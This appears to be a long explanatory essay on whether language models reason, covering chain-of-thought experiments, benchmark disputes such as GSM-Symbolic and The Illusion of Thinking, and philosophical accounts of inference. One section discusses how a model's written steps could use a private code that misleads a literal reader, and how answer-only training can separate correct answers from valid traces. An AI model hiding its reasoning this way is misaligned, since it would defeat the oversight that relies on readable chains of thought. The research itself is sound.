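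The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, so Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, in which the total starts again from zero after reaching a limit, as on a clock face. This task has a shortcut that lets the work be done in parallel. The other three tasks, which were combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit, probably have no such shortcut. The networks needed many layers for these three, or failed altogether, when they couldn't write out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps let them succeed as long as they had a small minimum number of layers.

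### Maze solutions after irrelevant notes

In these experiments the written steps were correct and relevant, but a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University found a task in which false or irrelevant steps helped just as much. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

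The correct steps came from A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores the cell on that list with the lowest sum of two numbers, the steps taken to reach it and the estimated steps remaining. The estimate ignores walls, so from (1, 3) to (2, 5) it is 1 + 2 = 3. A trace lists every cell the search adds or explores, with both numbers. *Beyond A\** (2024) had already trained transformers on such traces. Traces suit this question because a program can check every line, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

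Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and paths. A second model got the same mazes and correct paths, but each trace came from a different maze. A third got only the paths. They then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of each type. The figures below are for models trained on mazes without loops, and a path counted as correct if it reached the goal without crossing a wall:

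| Training | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The second model never produced a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the first and better on the caves. With training on mazes with loops instead, irrelevant traces gave clearly better results, with 89.1 per cent correct on the same type of maze compared with 56.2 per cent.

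Correct training traces did not guarantee correct reasoning either. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any it had trained on. For the hardest group, only 16.2 per cent of its paths were correct, and nearly half of those followed an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning sometimes made correct paths less likely to follow a valid trace. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with loops, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent but lowered the share of those with a valid trace from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The group's *Position* (2025) points out that such training usually rewards only the answer, so it does not encourage the model to produce a correct trace.

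These results show that traces can help a network in ways other than teaching it the method they describe. *Position* suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. The models may also learn something general about mazes, such as which cells are next to each other, even from traces for the wrong maze.

It is harder to conclude that written steps in general involve no reasoning. A path is a list of moves, so a model can work through the maze while it writes the answer. Many other tasks have a one-word or one-number answer, which leaves no room for this. A trace unrelated to the current maze cannot store results about it, so it is at best a kind of filler. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that even large amounts of filler leave a fixed-depth network within TC0, so filler won't be enough for a short-answer task that needs more than TC0.

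The experiment also compares two ways of training, and a model trained on correct traces may still depend on them. One of the group's own results supports this possibility. When they swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent. Plausibly, a network can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but does worse when it can't tell which kind it has.

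### Changing the text

A more direct test is to change what a model has written and let it continue from there. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into some of language models' chains of thought, cut others short and replaced others with filler. On some tasks these changes usually altered the answer, while on others the model mostly gave the same answer anyway. Filler alone did not improve answers as a chain of thought usually does. In 2025 Paul Bogdan and colleagues had reasoning models rewrite single sentences many times, and found that a few sentences had far more influence than the rest. These often set out a plan or returned to an earlier step.

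So written steps sometimes cause the answer, and the maze results do not contradict this. Theory suggests that a model may not need what it writes if it can solve the problem in one pass. If the problem needs more sequential steps than its layers allow, the model has to store some of the intermediate results in the text.

### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose an account of what the text does. They compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Whatever the person needs later has to be on the board, but it need not include every calculation, and it may be in a private shorthand. In the same way, the tokens are all that a model needs to carry over from one pass to the next. (Systems do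 keep earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute them from the tokens.)

Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, one multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second to last, and so on, and adds up the products. For the sixth, this gives

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42.$$

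A program that writes one number at a time needs the first five to calculate the sixth. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't show how the program got 42, because it contains none of the multiplications. A program could also write only every second number and calculate the missing ones again each time.

The written numbers might not mean what they appear to mean either. Another program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and report 42. A reader who took the 24 literally would think it was a mistake, but changing it to 25 would make the program read 15 and report 44. The program's answer therefore depends on the text, even though the text is wrong when read literally.

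The edit also reveals the code here, because the answer changes just as it should if 24 stands for 14. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude was informative for the same reason. A change in the answer alone is weaker evidence, since it shows that a model uses the text but not how the model interprets it.

Levy and colleagues show that such codes are possible, but this doesn't mean that language models commonly use them. They suggest that using words in their usual sense may be easier for a model, because it has learned from vast amounts of ordinary language and maintaining a private code takes extra computation. They leave open how far this holds. They also note that if a text had to both store results and explain the calculation, the best form for one purpose might be poor for the other.

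A chain of thought can therefore count as reasoning in the process sense even if it doesn't explain how the model reached each step. The Catalan numbers would count in either notation, but a trace of a different maze would not.

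## What tests of behaviour show about reasoning

Tracing the steps inside a language model is slow, and researchers have done it mostly for short prompts. But anyone can check a model's answers, so the public argument over whether models reason has relied mainly on tests of behaviour.

Most of these tests assume that someone who understands a method can apply it to new problems of the same kind. A girl who can work out what 6 pencils cost at 40 cents each should also be able to work out what 7 pears cost at 30 cents each, even if the question adds that two of the pears are green. If she can add up a bill with 3 items, she should be able to add up one with 30, though it will take her longer and she may make a mistake. So if a model's accuracy falls sharply when the details change but the logic stays the same, or when the same method needs more steps, the model may have been relying on similar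 problems in its training data.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. It is so widely used that models may have been trained on its test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them, with the models writing out their steps.

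Most models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87 per cent on the originals to an average of 79.1 per cent. Its scores on its best and worst sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 percentage points, although every set needed the same steps. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Chance explains part of this. If a model has a 79 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about 4 points from set to set, and Gemma's varied by only 3. The score on the 100 original questions is also subject to chance. In 2025 Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the statistical test in *GSM-Symbolic* was unsuitable for comparing two sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drop is not significant under Ivanova's assumptions. For GPT-4o, the drop was only a tenth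 of a point.

Two other changes had much larger effects. The researchers made some problems longer. In the shorter version of one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The longest version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes 25 per cent off any bill over $10. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

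| Model | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

An early reasoning model, o1-preview, solved the longer problems without difficulty, so even in 2024 not every language model did worse as problems got longer. The irrelevant remarks, however, lowered every model's score. In another experiment, the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant remark. This helped some of the weaker models but made no real difference to others, even though the examples showed exactly which steps were needed.

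Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi mistakes support this, since school problems that mention a smaller number of items often call for subtraction. But pupils also learn that every sentence in a school problem usually matters, and some added remarks invite a misreading. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader could reasonably take it into account. The researchers compared the models with their own expectations of a grade-school student, not with real students' scores.

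### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A problem with new numbers still looks like thousands of others, so Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the general procedure the same. One task was addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 36 is 63 in base 10 but 64 in base 9, because 7 + 6 makes four ones and one nine to carry.

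These are some of GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its steps:

| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out a program's result, if lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, from premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% |
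| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |

GPT-4 did little better than guessing on the chess task with swapped pieces, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. It usually gave correct answers to questions that checked whether it had understood the new rules. For instance, it was right 90 per cent of the time when asked for the number that follows a given number in base 9.

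Familiarity mattered more than closeness to the usual rules. GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. A general method of addition would work no better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions, but not that they only recite. Most scores under the altered rules were above chance, and GPT-4 tended to do better under those rules on items where it also did better under the usual ones. Some of the altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. For example, a musician naming a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it.

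The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these scores are out of date. They still show why a near-perfect score on a standard task is weak evidence that a model uses a general method.

### Puzzles that can grow

In June 2025 a group at Apple tested whether models can go on applying a method as problems get longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary and whose every move a program could check:

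- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to change places by sliding and jumping. With $n$ of each colour, this takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
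- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard models built on the same base, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles while writing less, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, most of them began to fail with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

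Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. In small puzzles, the right solution often appeared early in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought, followed by wrong ones. In medium puzzles it appeared late, and in large ones it never appeared.

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics replied that the models could already produce the method for this famous puzzle, so including it in the prompt added nothing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle and got the same result.

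### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, at most five pairs can cross, but the original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every attempt at these as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases. Their revised version still reports the collapse at three pairs, where a solution exists.

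Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the length of text a model can produce. The limit in the experiment was 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. The revised version leaves out everything above 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most of the collapses came well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and he quotes one output that gives this reason. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move in the middle of one. Shojaee and colleagues report that for eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

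The models may have known how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and occasionally slipped, but a constant rate of slips doesn't fit their results. Even rare slips add up over a long answer. By Lawsen's calculation, a model that gets 99.99 per cent of tokens right has only a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. But if the rate is constant, a model whose first mistake typically comes at around move 40 makes about one mistake every 40 moves, and it would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so each move must have become less reliable as the number of disks grew.

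More disks are harder to keep track of, but they probably don't make planning harder. One well-known method alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. To find that legal move, the solver has to know where all the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to test whether errors come from planning or from tracking. The prompt contains the strategy, and the model writes down its move and the resulting position at every step, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

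Lawsen had also asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures. So the models could state the general method, even if they couldn't carry it out step by step. This is good evidence of knowledge but weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and they could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of such tools for their purposes, and compare it to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand.

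### The puzzles rerun

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, and had trouble with as few as four disks. In most trials, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

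Results on River Crossing were very different when every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, the size the Apple group had used for three pairs. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back for the next. Nobody leaves their partner, so the rule about agents never matters, and all 197 crossings follow the same pattern. With a boat for three, the solver has to split pairs up and check each combination. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say they use size only to compare puzzles of the same kind, and they suspect that models find River Crossing hard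 because the web contains few examples of it.

The corrections leave a narrower finding, that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple method over a hundred or more exact steps in their own text, although they could write a program to do it. This is a real limit, but it does not support the general conclusion that their reasoning is an illusion.

### Proofs nobody had seen

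Later reasoning models soon had much greater successes. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine quotes a comment by the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that even very successful mathematicians may list this feat on their CVs all their lives. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Quanta reports that the model did it in one shot.

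This is the strongest behavioural evidence so far because nobody knew the answer, so the model can't have recalled the finished proof. Its training data could still have included the parts, since the tools from algebraic number theory were in the literature and other proofs may combine tools in similar ways. But mathematicians also learn the parts of their proofs in training, and people don't usually conclude that they haven't reasoned. If "pattern matching" includes finding an unexpected combination of known methods that settles an 80-year-old problem, it no longer contrasts with reasoning in the behavioural sense.

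Reasoning in the behavioural sense also requires reliability, which one proof can't show. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but readers can't tell from an announcement how many similar problems a model failed to solve. GSM-Symbolic and the puzzles are better tests of reliability because the researchers fixed the questions beforehand and counted every failure.

The failures at eight disks and the success with Erdős's problem are also less contradictory than they look, because they involve different models, about a year apart, and different kinds of task. A single wrong move spoils a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a model working on a proof can try an idea, find the flaw and start again, because only the final proof has to be correct.

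### Errors by whose standard

A test also needs a standard for the right answer, which is not always obvious. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on "if" sentences in four languages. In one item, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question is whether it is true, based on what Mary says, that Paul got €50. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

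People said no to questions like the one about the lawn more than 88 per cent of the time, and yes to questions like the one about the pizza 57 per cent of the time. The researchers counted these as the correct answers. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the logician's definition, under which an "if" sentence implies nothing about what happens when its condition is false, and they scored badly. Eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if". This gives the correct answer for the lawn but not for the pizza, so Llama 3.3 got 97.2 per cent on sentences like the lawn one and 16.7 per cent on sentences like the pizza one.

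The usual human answer about the lawn would be a mistake in a logic exam, since Paul might have earned €50 for washing the car, but it is sensible in conversation, because Mary's promise suggests that Paul gets the money only for mowing. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but not what speakers imply. Their results therefore show that many models interpret such sentences differently from people, but not that GPT-5 is bad at deduction.

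### Slips and missing abilities

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says when tired or distracted. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to their tests. People would probably also do worse in base 9 under time pressure, but Wu and colleagues expect they would manage given enough time to think and correct themselves. If so, people's failures would be failures of performance.

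The same defence can be made for models, but if every failure counts as a slip, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. The defence becomes testable when it includes a prediction of what would make the failure go away, such as more time or a reminder of the method.

GPT-4's results in other bases allow such a test, because Wu and colleagues also gave it worked examples:

| Base | No example | One example | 16 examples |
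|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |

One example is very little to learn base 8 addition from, so it probably just prompted GPT-4 to use an ability it already had. Its earlier mistakes look like failures to use that ability. In base 9, one example helped much less. Sixteen examples may have taught the model something it couldn't do before, though it still got about one answer in nine wrong.

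The other tests also give mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when given shorter requests, which is evidence that long outputs weren't the only cause. Irrelevant remarks still caused mistakes in several models after they were shown worked examples, which suggests that the problem was more than carelessness. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, so the models' results on them don't count as failures.

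*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many further weaknesses. Models' answers can change with the order of the information or the wording of a logically equivalent question, and early figures can have too much influence on later estimates. People have such biases too, and models may pick them up from human writing or from the human raters who help train them. Other failures are less human, such as earlier information disrupting a model's recall of later updates much more than it does a person's. Much of the evidence in the survey comes from older models, so it is a better guide to kinds of failure than to how often current models fail.

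A mistake that people also make can't by itself show that a model doesn't reason, unless it shows the same about people. But people and models may make the same mistake for different reasons. An irrelevant remark may mislead a person because she assumes the speaker had a reason to mention it, while a model may have learned that similar remarks usually come before a subtraction.

### From answers to the process behind them

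Researchers can rule out some explanations of how a system gets its answers by testing its behaviour, without looking inside it. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, few enough for a large model to memorise, but 81 million ways to add one four-digit number to another. GPT-4 still got 83.4 per cent of four-digit sums right in base 10, so it almost certainly had some way of working them out. In base 16 its accuracy fell from 74 per cent for two digits to 9.1 per cent for four, so it probably wasn't using a general method that works in any base.

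Researchers can't work out a network's method from its answers alone, because different methods can give the same answers. The addition taught in school and Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of combining a rough estimate with a last digit both give 95 for 36 + 59. Mistakes sometimes reveal more than correct answers, as with the network that counted button presses and failed on unusual totals. But a mistake can also have more than one possible cause. A model that answered 85 might have failed to carry the 1, or its estimate of the sum might have been too low.

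## What philosophers require of an inference

Someone who knew every step that led a system to its answer would still have to decide whether those steps were inferences. One thought can cause another without any inference taking place. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, borrows an example from John Turri. Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and because of a random fault in his brain, this belief causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. Wilt hasn't inferred anything about football from the lettuce.

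The same can happen without a fault. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) describes a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought "But there is so much suffering in the world". The step is regular and depends on what the thoughts are about, but the fun isn't his reason for believing in the suffering. By contrast, a woman makes an inference when she wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. Philosophers disagree about what she does that Wilt and the depressive don't.

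### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The rain example comes from *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012). The woman's inference is quick and takes little effort, but it is conscious and something she does. Boghossian explains this with the taking condition, which requires her to take her premises to support her conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The depressive doesn't take the fact that he is having fun to support anything about suffering, so he makes no inference.

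The idea goes back to Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who held that to infer is to make a judgment because one recognises that other truths justify it. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel repeats a common criticism that this definition leaves out bad inferences and inferences from false premises. The taking condition includes them, since people can take a horoscope to support a prediction about an exam.

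The condition also fits the way people talk about their conclusions. When the woman thinks "it rained, so the streets are wet", "so" seems to express that she takes the rain to support her conclusion. And it would be very odd to say, "My horoscope promises great things, so I'll pass, but horoscopes are no evidence that I'll pass."

### The tortoise's regress

A problem for this view goes back to a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. Carroll's argument is about a triangle, but the rain example works just as well. The tortoise accepts these two premises:

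1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

The tortoise doesn't yet accept that the streets are wet. Achilles points out that the conclusion must be true if (1) and (2) are. The tortoise agrees and adds this as (3), but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can then only say that the conclusion must be true if (1), (2) and (3) are. The tortoise adds that as (4), and so on forever. Someone who only accepts premises, however many, has not yet inferred anything.

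If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing a further premise, the woman has the same problem as the tortoise. She would also have to take the longer list of premises to support the conclusion, which would mean believing yet another premise, and so on without end.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference?"*, shows that the problem is hard to avoid even if the taking isn't a premise. Suppose its content is general, for example that all arguments of a certain form are good. The woman then has to apply it to the rain, which seems to require an inference: arguments of this form are good, this argument has that form, so it is good. Suppose instead that the taking is only about the rain and the streets. People can make any number of new inferences, so she can't have had a separate taking ready for each. She would have to derive this one from something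 more general, which again requires an inference. Wright adds that moving these steps to some unconscious part of her brain doesn't help, because a brain can't complete an infinite series either.

### Boghossian's grades of inference

In his 2018 essay, Boghossian sorts the things that people call inference by how explicit they are:

| Level | Example | What the thinker does |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Working out a proof | Asks what follows, sees that the premises support the conclusion, and knows why |
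| 1.75 | The same, with a less expert thinker | Sees that the premises support the conclusion, but doesn't know why |
| 1.5 | Rain and wet streets | Draws the conclusion at once, with no conscious thought about support |
| 1.25 | A child sees Jill's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is hiding behind another one | Does the same, and may be unable to think about support at all |

Boghossian excludes what people call inference in animals, the visual system and computers. He argues that in the kind of inference that matters for the theory of knowledge, the premises are the thinker's reason for the conclusion. Her belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and she is responsible for how well she reasoned. This responsibility distinguishes reasoning from a process like digestion, which can also go well or badly but for which nobody blames people. When a machine goes wrong, we hold its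 designers, builders or users responsible. He also finds it hard to see how animals could have chosen to think otherwise.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith uses a different criterion for reasoning. A frog will keep snapping at a pellet that looks like a fly. A nesting plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover's behavior as reasoning because the bird combines what it sees with stored information. Boghossian replies that the depressive isn't reasoning, even though his thoughts also interact on the basis of their content.

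At levels 1.5 and 1.25, people don't notice themselves taking their premises to support their conclusions, but Boghossian holds that they do so tacitly. Someone who has used a phone for a year no longer thinks about how to unlock it, but her knowledge of the steps still guides her fingers, and she can recall the steps if something goes wrong.

His answer to the regress has two parts. First, a basic taking is an intuition, not the result of an inference. The thinker has a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be too. Second, a taking can guide a thinker without a further inference. A tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right, and this intention guides his stroke without his reasoning about it.

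Smithies thinks the tennis example supports the other side. The player hits a backhand because he intends to hit one if the ball comes to his left and believes that it is coming to his left. That step has the form of an inference, even if he has no time to make it consciously. Smithies also sees a conflict between the two halves of Boghossian's defence. Intuitions are conscious experiences, so a tacit taking can't be one, and Boghossian is left without an answer to the regress for the ordinary inferences that need tacit takings. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports a related worry from Eric Marcus. If an inference needs the support of some attitude, that attitude will need support too, even if it is an intuition instead of a belief.

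### Inference without taking

Wright concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Any account that avoids the regress has to allow some steps in thought that are proper even though nothing in the thinker certifies them, and he sees no reason why an inference can't be one of these steps. He proposes that a person infers *q* from *p* if she accepts *p* and moves to accept *q* for the reason that she accepts *p*. This makes inference a special case of acting for a reason. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge can go to the kitchen for that reason without thinking of it as a reason. Children and clever dogs can also act for reasons in this way.

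Wright admits that he has no analysis of what it is to do something for a reason, so his proposal doesn't explain what was missing in Wilt's case. The taking condition doesn't explain it either, as Smithies shows with a variation on the depressive. Suppose the man does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and by mere association this makes him believe that he is the King of Spain. That is plainly not an inference. It would still not be an inference if the same thoughts, by the same kind of association, made him believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then take the premise to support the conclusion and believe the conclusion because of that, so the taking condition seems to be met, but the "because" is not of the right kind.

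This objection is more serious than the regress, because it would remain even if Boghossian's answer to the regress worked. It shows that taking can't be what separates inference from association, though taking may still be necessary for inference.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that a person can make an inference without taking the premises to support the conclusion. They distinguish treating one thing as support for another from representing it as support. A man might think that his keys are in his bag or his jacket, find that they aren't in his jacket, and conclude that they are in his bag. He treats his premises as support for his conclusion, but he needn't have any thought about support.

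Explaining why the remark about the horoscope is odd doesn't require such a thought either. It could be odd just because nobody should draw a conclusion while believing that the premises don't support it, and someone with no opinion about whether they support it follows that rule. McHugh and Way compare it to believing something while thinking there is no reason to believe it, which is equally odd. That oddness doesn't show that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it, since having one belief would then require infinitely many.

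They also think the condition demands too much of young children and animals, who seem to make inferences without the concept of a reason. Boghossian replies that children probably grasp a simple notion of support at three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. Smithies points to younger children, such as a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" She seems to know who is there, and it's hard to see how she could without inferring it.

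### Rules built into a mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, define the right kind of cause. They ask what sort of psychological process inference is and leave aside whether it justifies anything. They start from the difference between inference and association, which change in different ways. Someone who infers that a fruit is yellow from its being a banana will stop if she learns that bananas are really red and that she has been the victim of an elaborate prank. If she merely associates the two ideas, learning this won't break the link, and only repeated experience of one without the other will.

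They also cite evidence that people follow logical rules without being aware of it. In a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people saw a sentence of the form "if *p*, then *q*" for two and a half seconds, and then *p* for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made *q* easier to process. When *q* was shown briefly instead, *p* did not become easier to process. An association should work in both directions, but the logical rule allows only the step from *p* to *q*.

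Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic form of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

- A and B are representations made up of parts, as a sentence is made up of words. A picture is different because one can cut it up anywhere and each piece will still show some of the scene.
- The system has a built-in rule such that A fits the "if" part and B fits the "then" part because of how their parts are arranged.
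- No other factor is responsible for the step from A to B.

For example, a mind might use the rule "if X is an AN, then X is an N", where A stands for any adjective and N for any noun, to move from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". A system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" also follows a rule, but the rule is about rain, so that step is not an inference. The contrast resembles the one Fodor and Pylyshyn drew between a machine with a single rule that covers every sentence of the form "P and Q" and a network with a separate connection for each case.

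The system doesn't have to contain a statement of the rule, so the tortoise has no extra premise to add to his list. A rule is built into a system if, whenever the system has a representation that fits the "if" part, it would produce one that fits the "then" part, provided nothing interfered. Interference includes things like lack of memory, brain damage or an interruption by another system, but not a further belief or desire. A man who wants a beer and knows where to find one may stay on the sofa because he also wants to stay sober, so the step from wanting to acting isn't built in. But it's hard to imagine someone who holds *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" clearly in mind, with no distraction or damage, and decides not to conclude *q*.

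The definition concerns what would happen without errors, which can differ greatly from what usually happens. Someone may have the rule even if their memory fails at most steps. Another person may not have the rule built in, yet the right thoughts may regularly follow one another through association alone. Counting correct steps therefore can't show whether a system has a rule.

Suppose a blow to the head makes a person think that Bob Dylan is Jesus just when she would normally have concluded *q*. A sceptic can ask why this counts as an error, since her built-in rule might include a clause about blows to the head. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the blow acts on her neurons, a level below her thoughts, so it interrupts the rule and isn't part of it. They accept that which rules a mind has may remain somewhat indeterminate.

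They think a built-in rule already serves the main function of taking, because it helps to produce the conclusion. The richer kind of taking, they add, also requires the person to be disposed to think "*p*, therefore *q*". A logician who has come to reject the rule behind the rain inference might still make the transition, because her mind is built that way, but she wouldn't endorse it.

The account has a drawback when a conclusion depends on what words mean. "Apples are coloured" follows from "apples are red", but the form of the sentences doesn't guarantee it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that the step is an inference only if the person also thinks that red things are coloured. Otherwise, they say, it is an association, which conditioning should be able to break. This claim is testable, but it implies that few of the conclusions people reach by weighing many small cues are inferences.

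### Inference as categorisation

In Siegel's example of such a conclusion, a man waiting at the post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. He is responding to a combination of what she says, her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but he couldn't name these features or connect them with kindness in general. Siegel counts this as an inference because how well founded the man's conclusion is depends on the information behind it.

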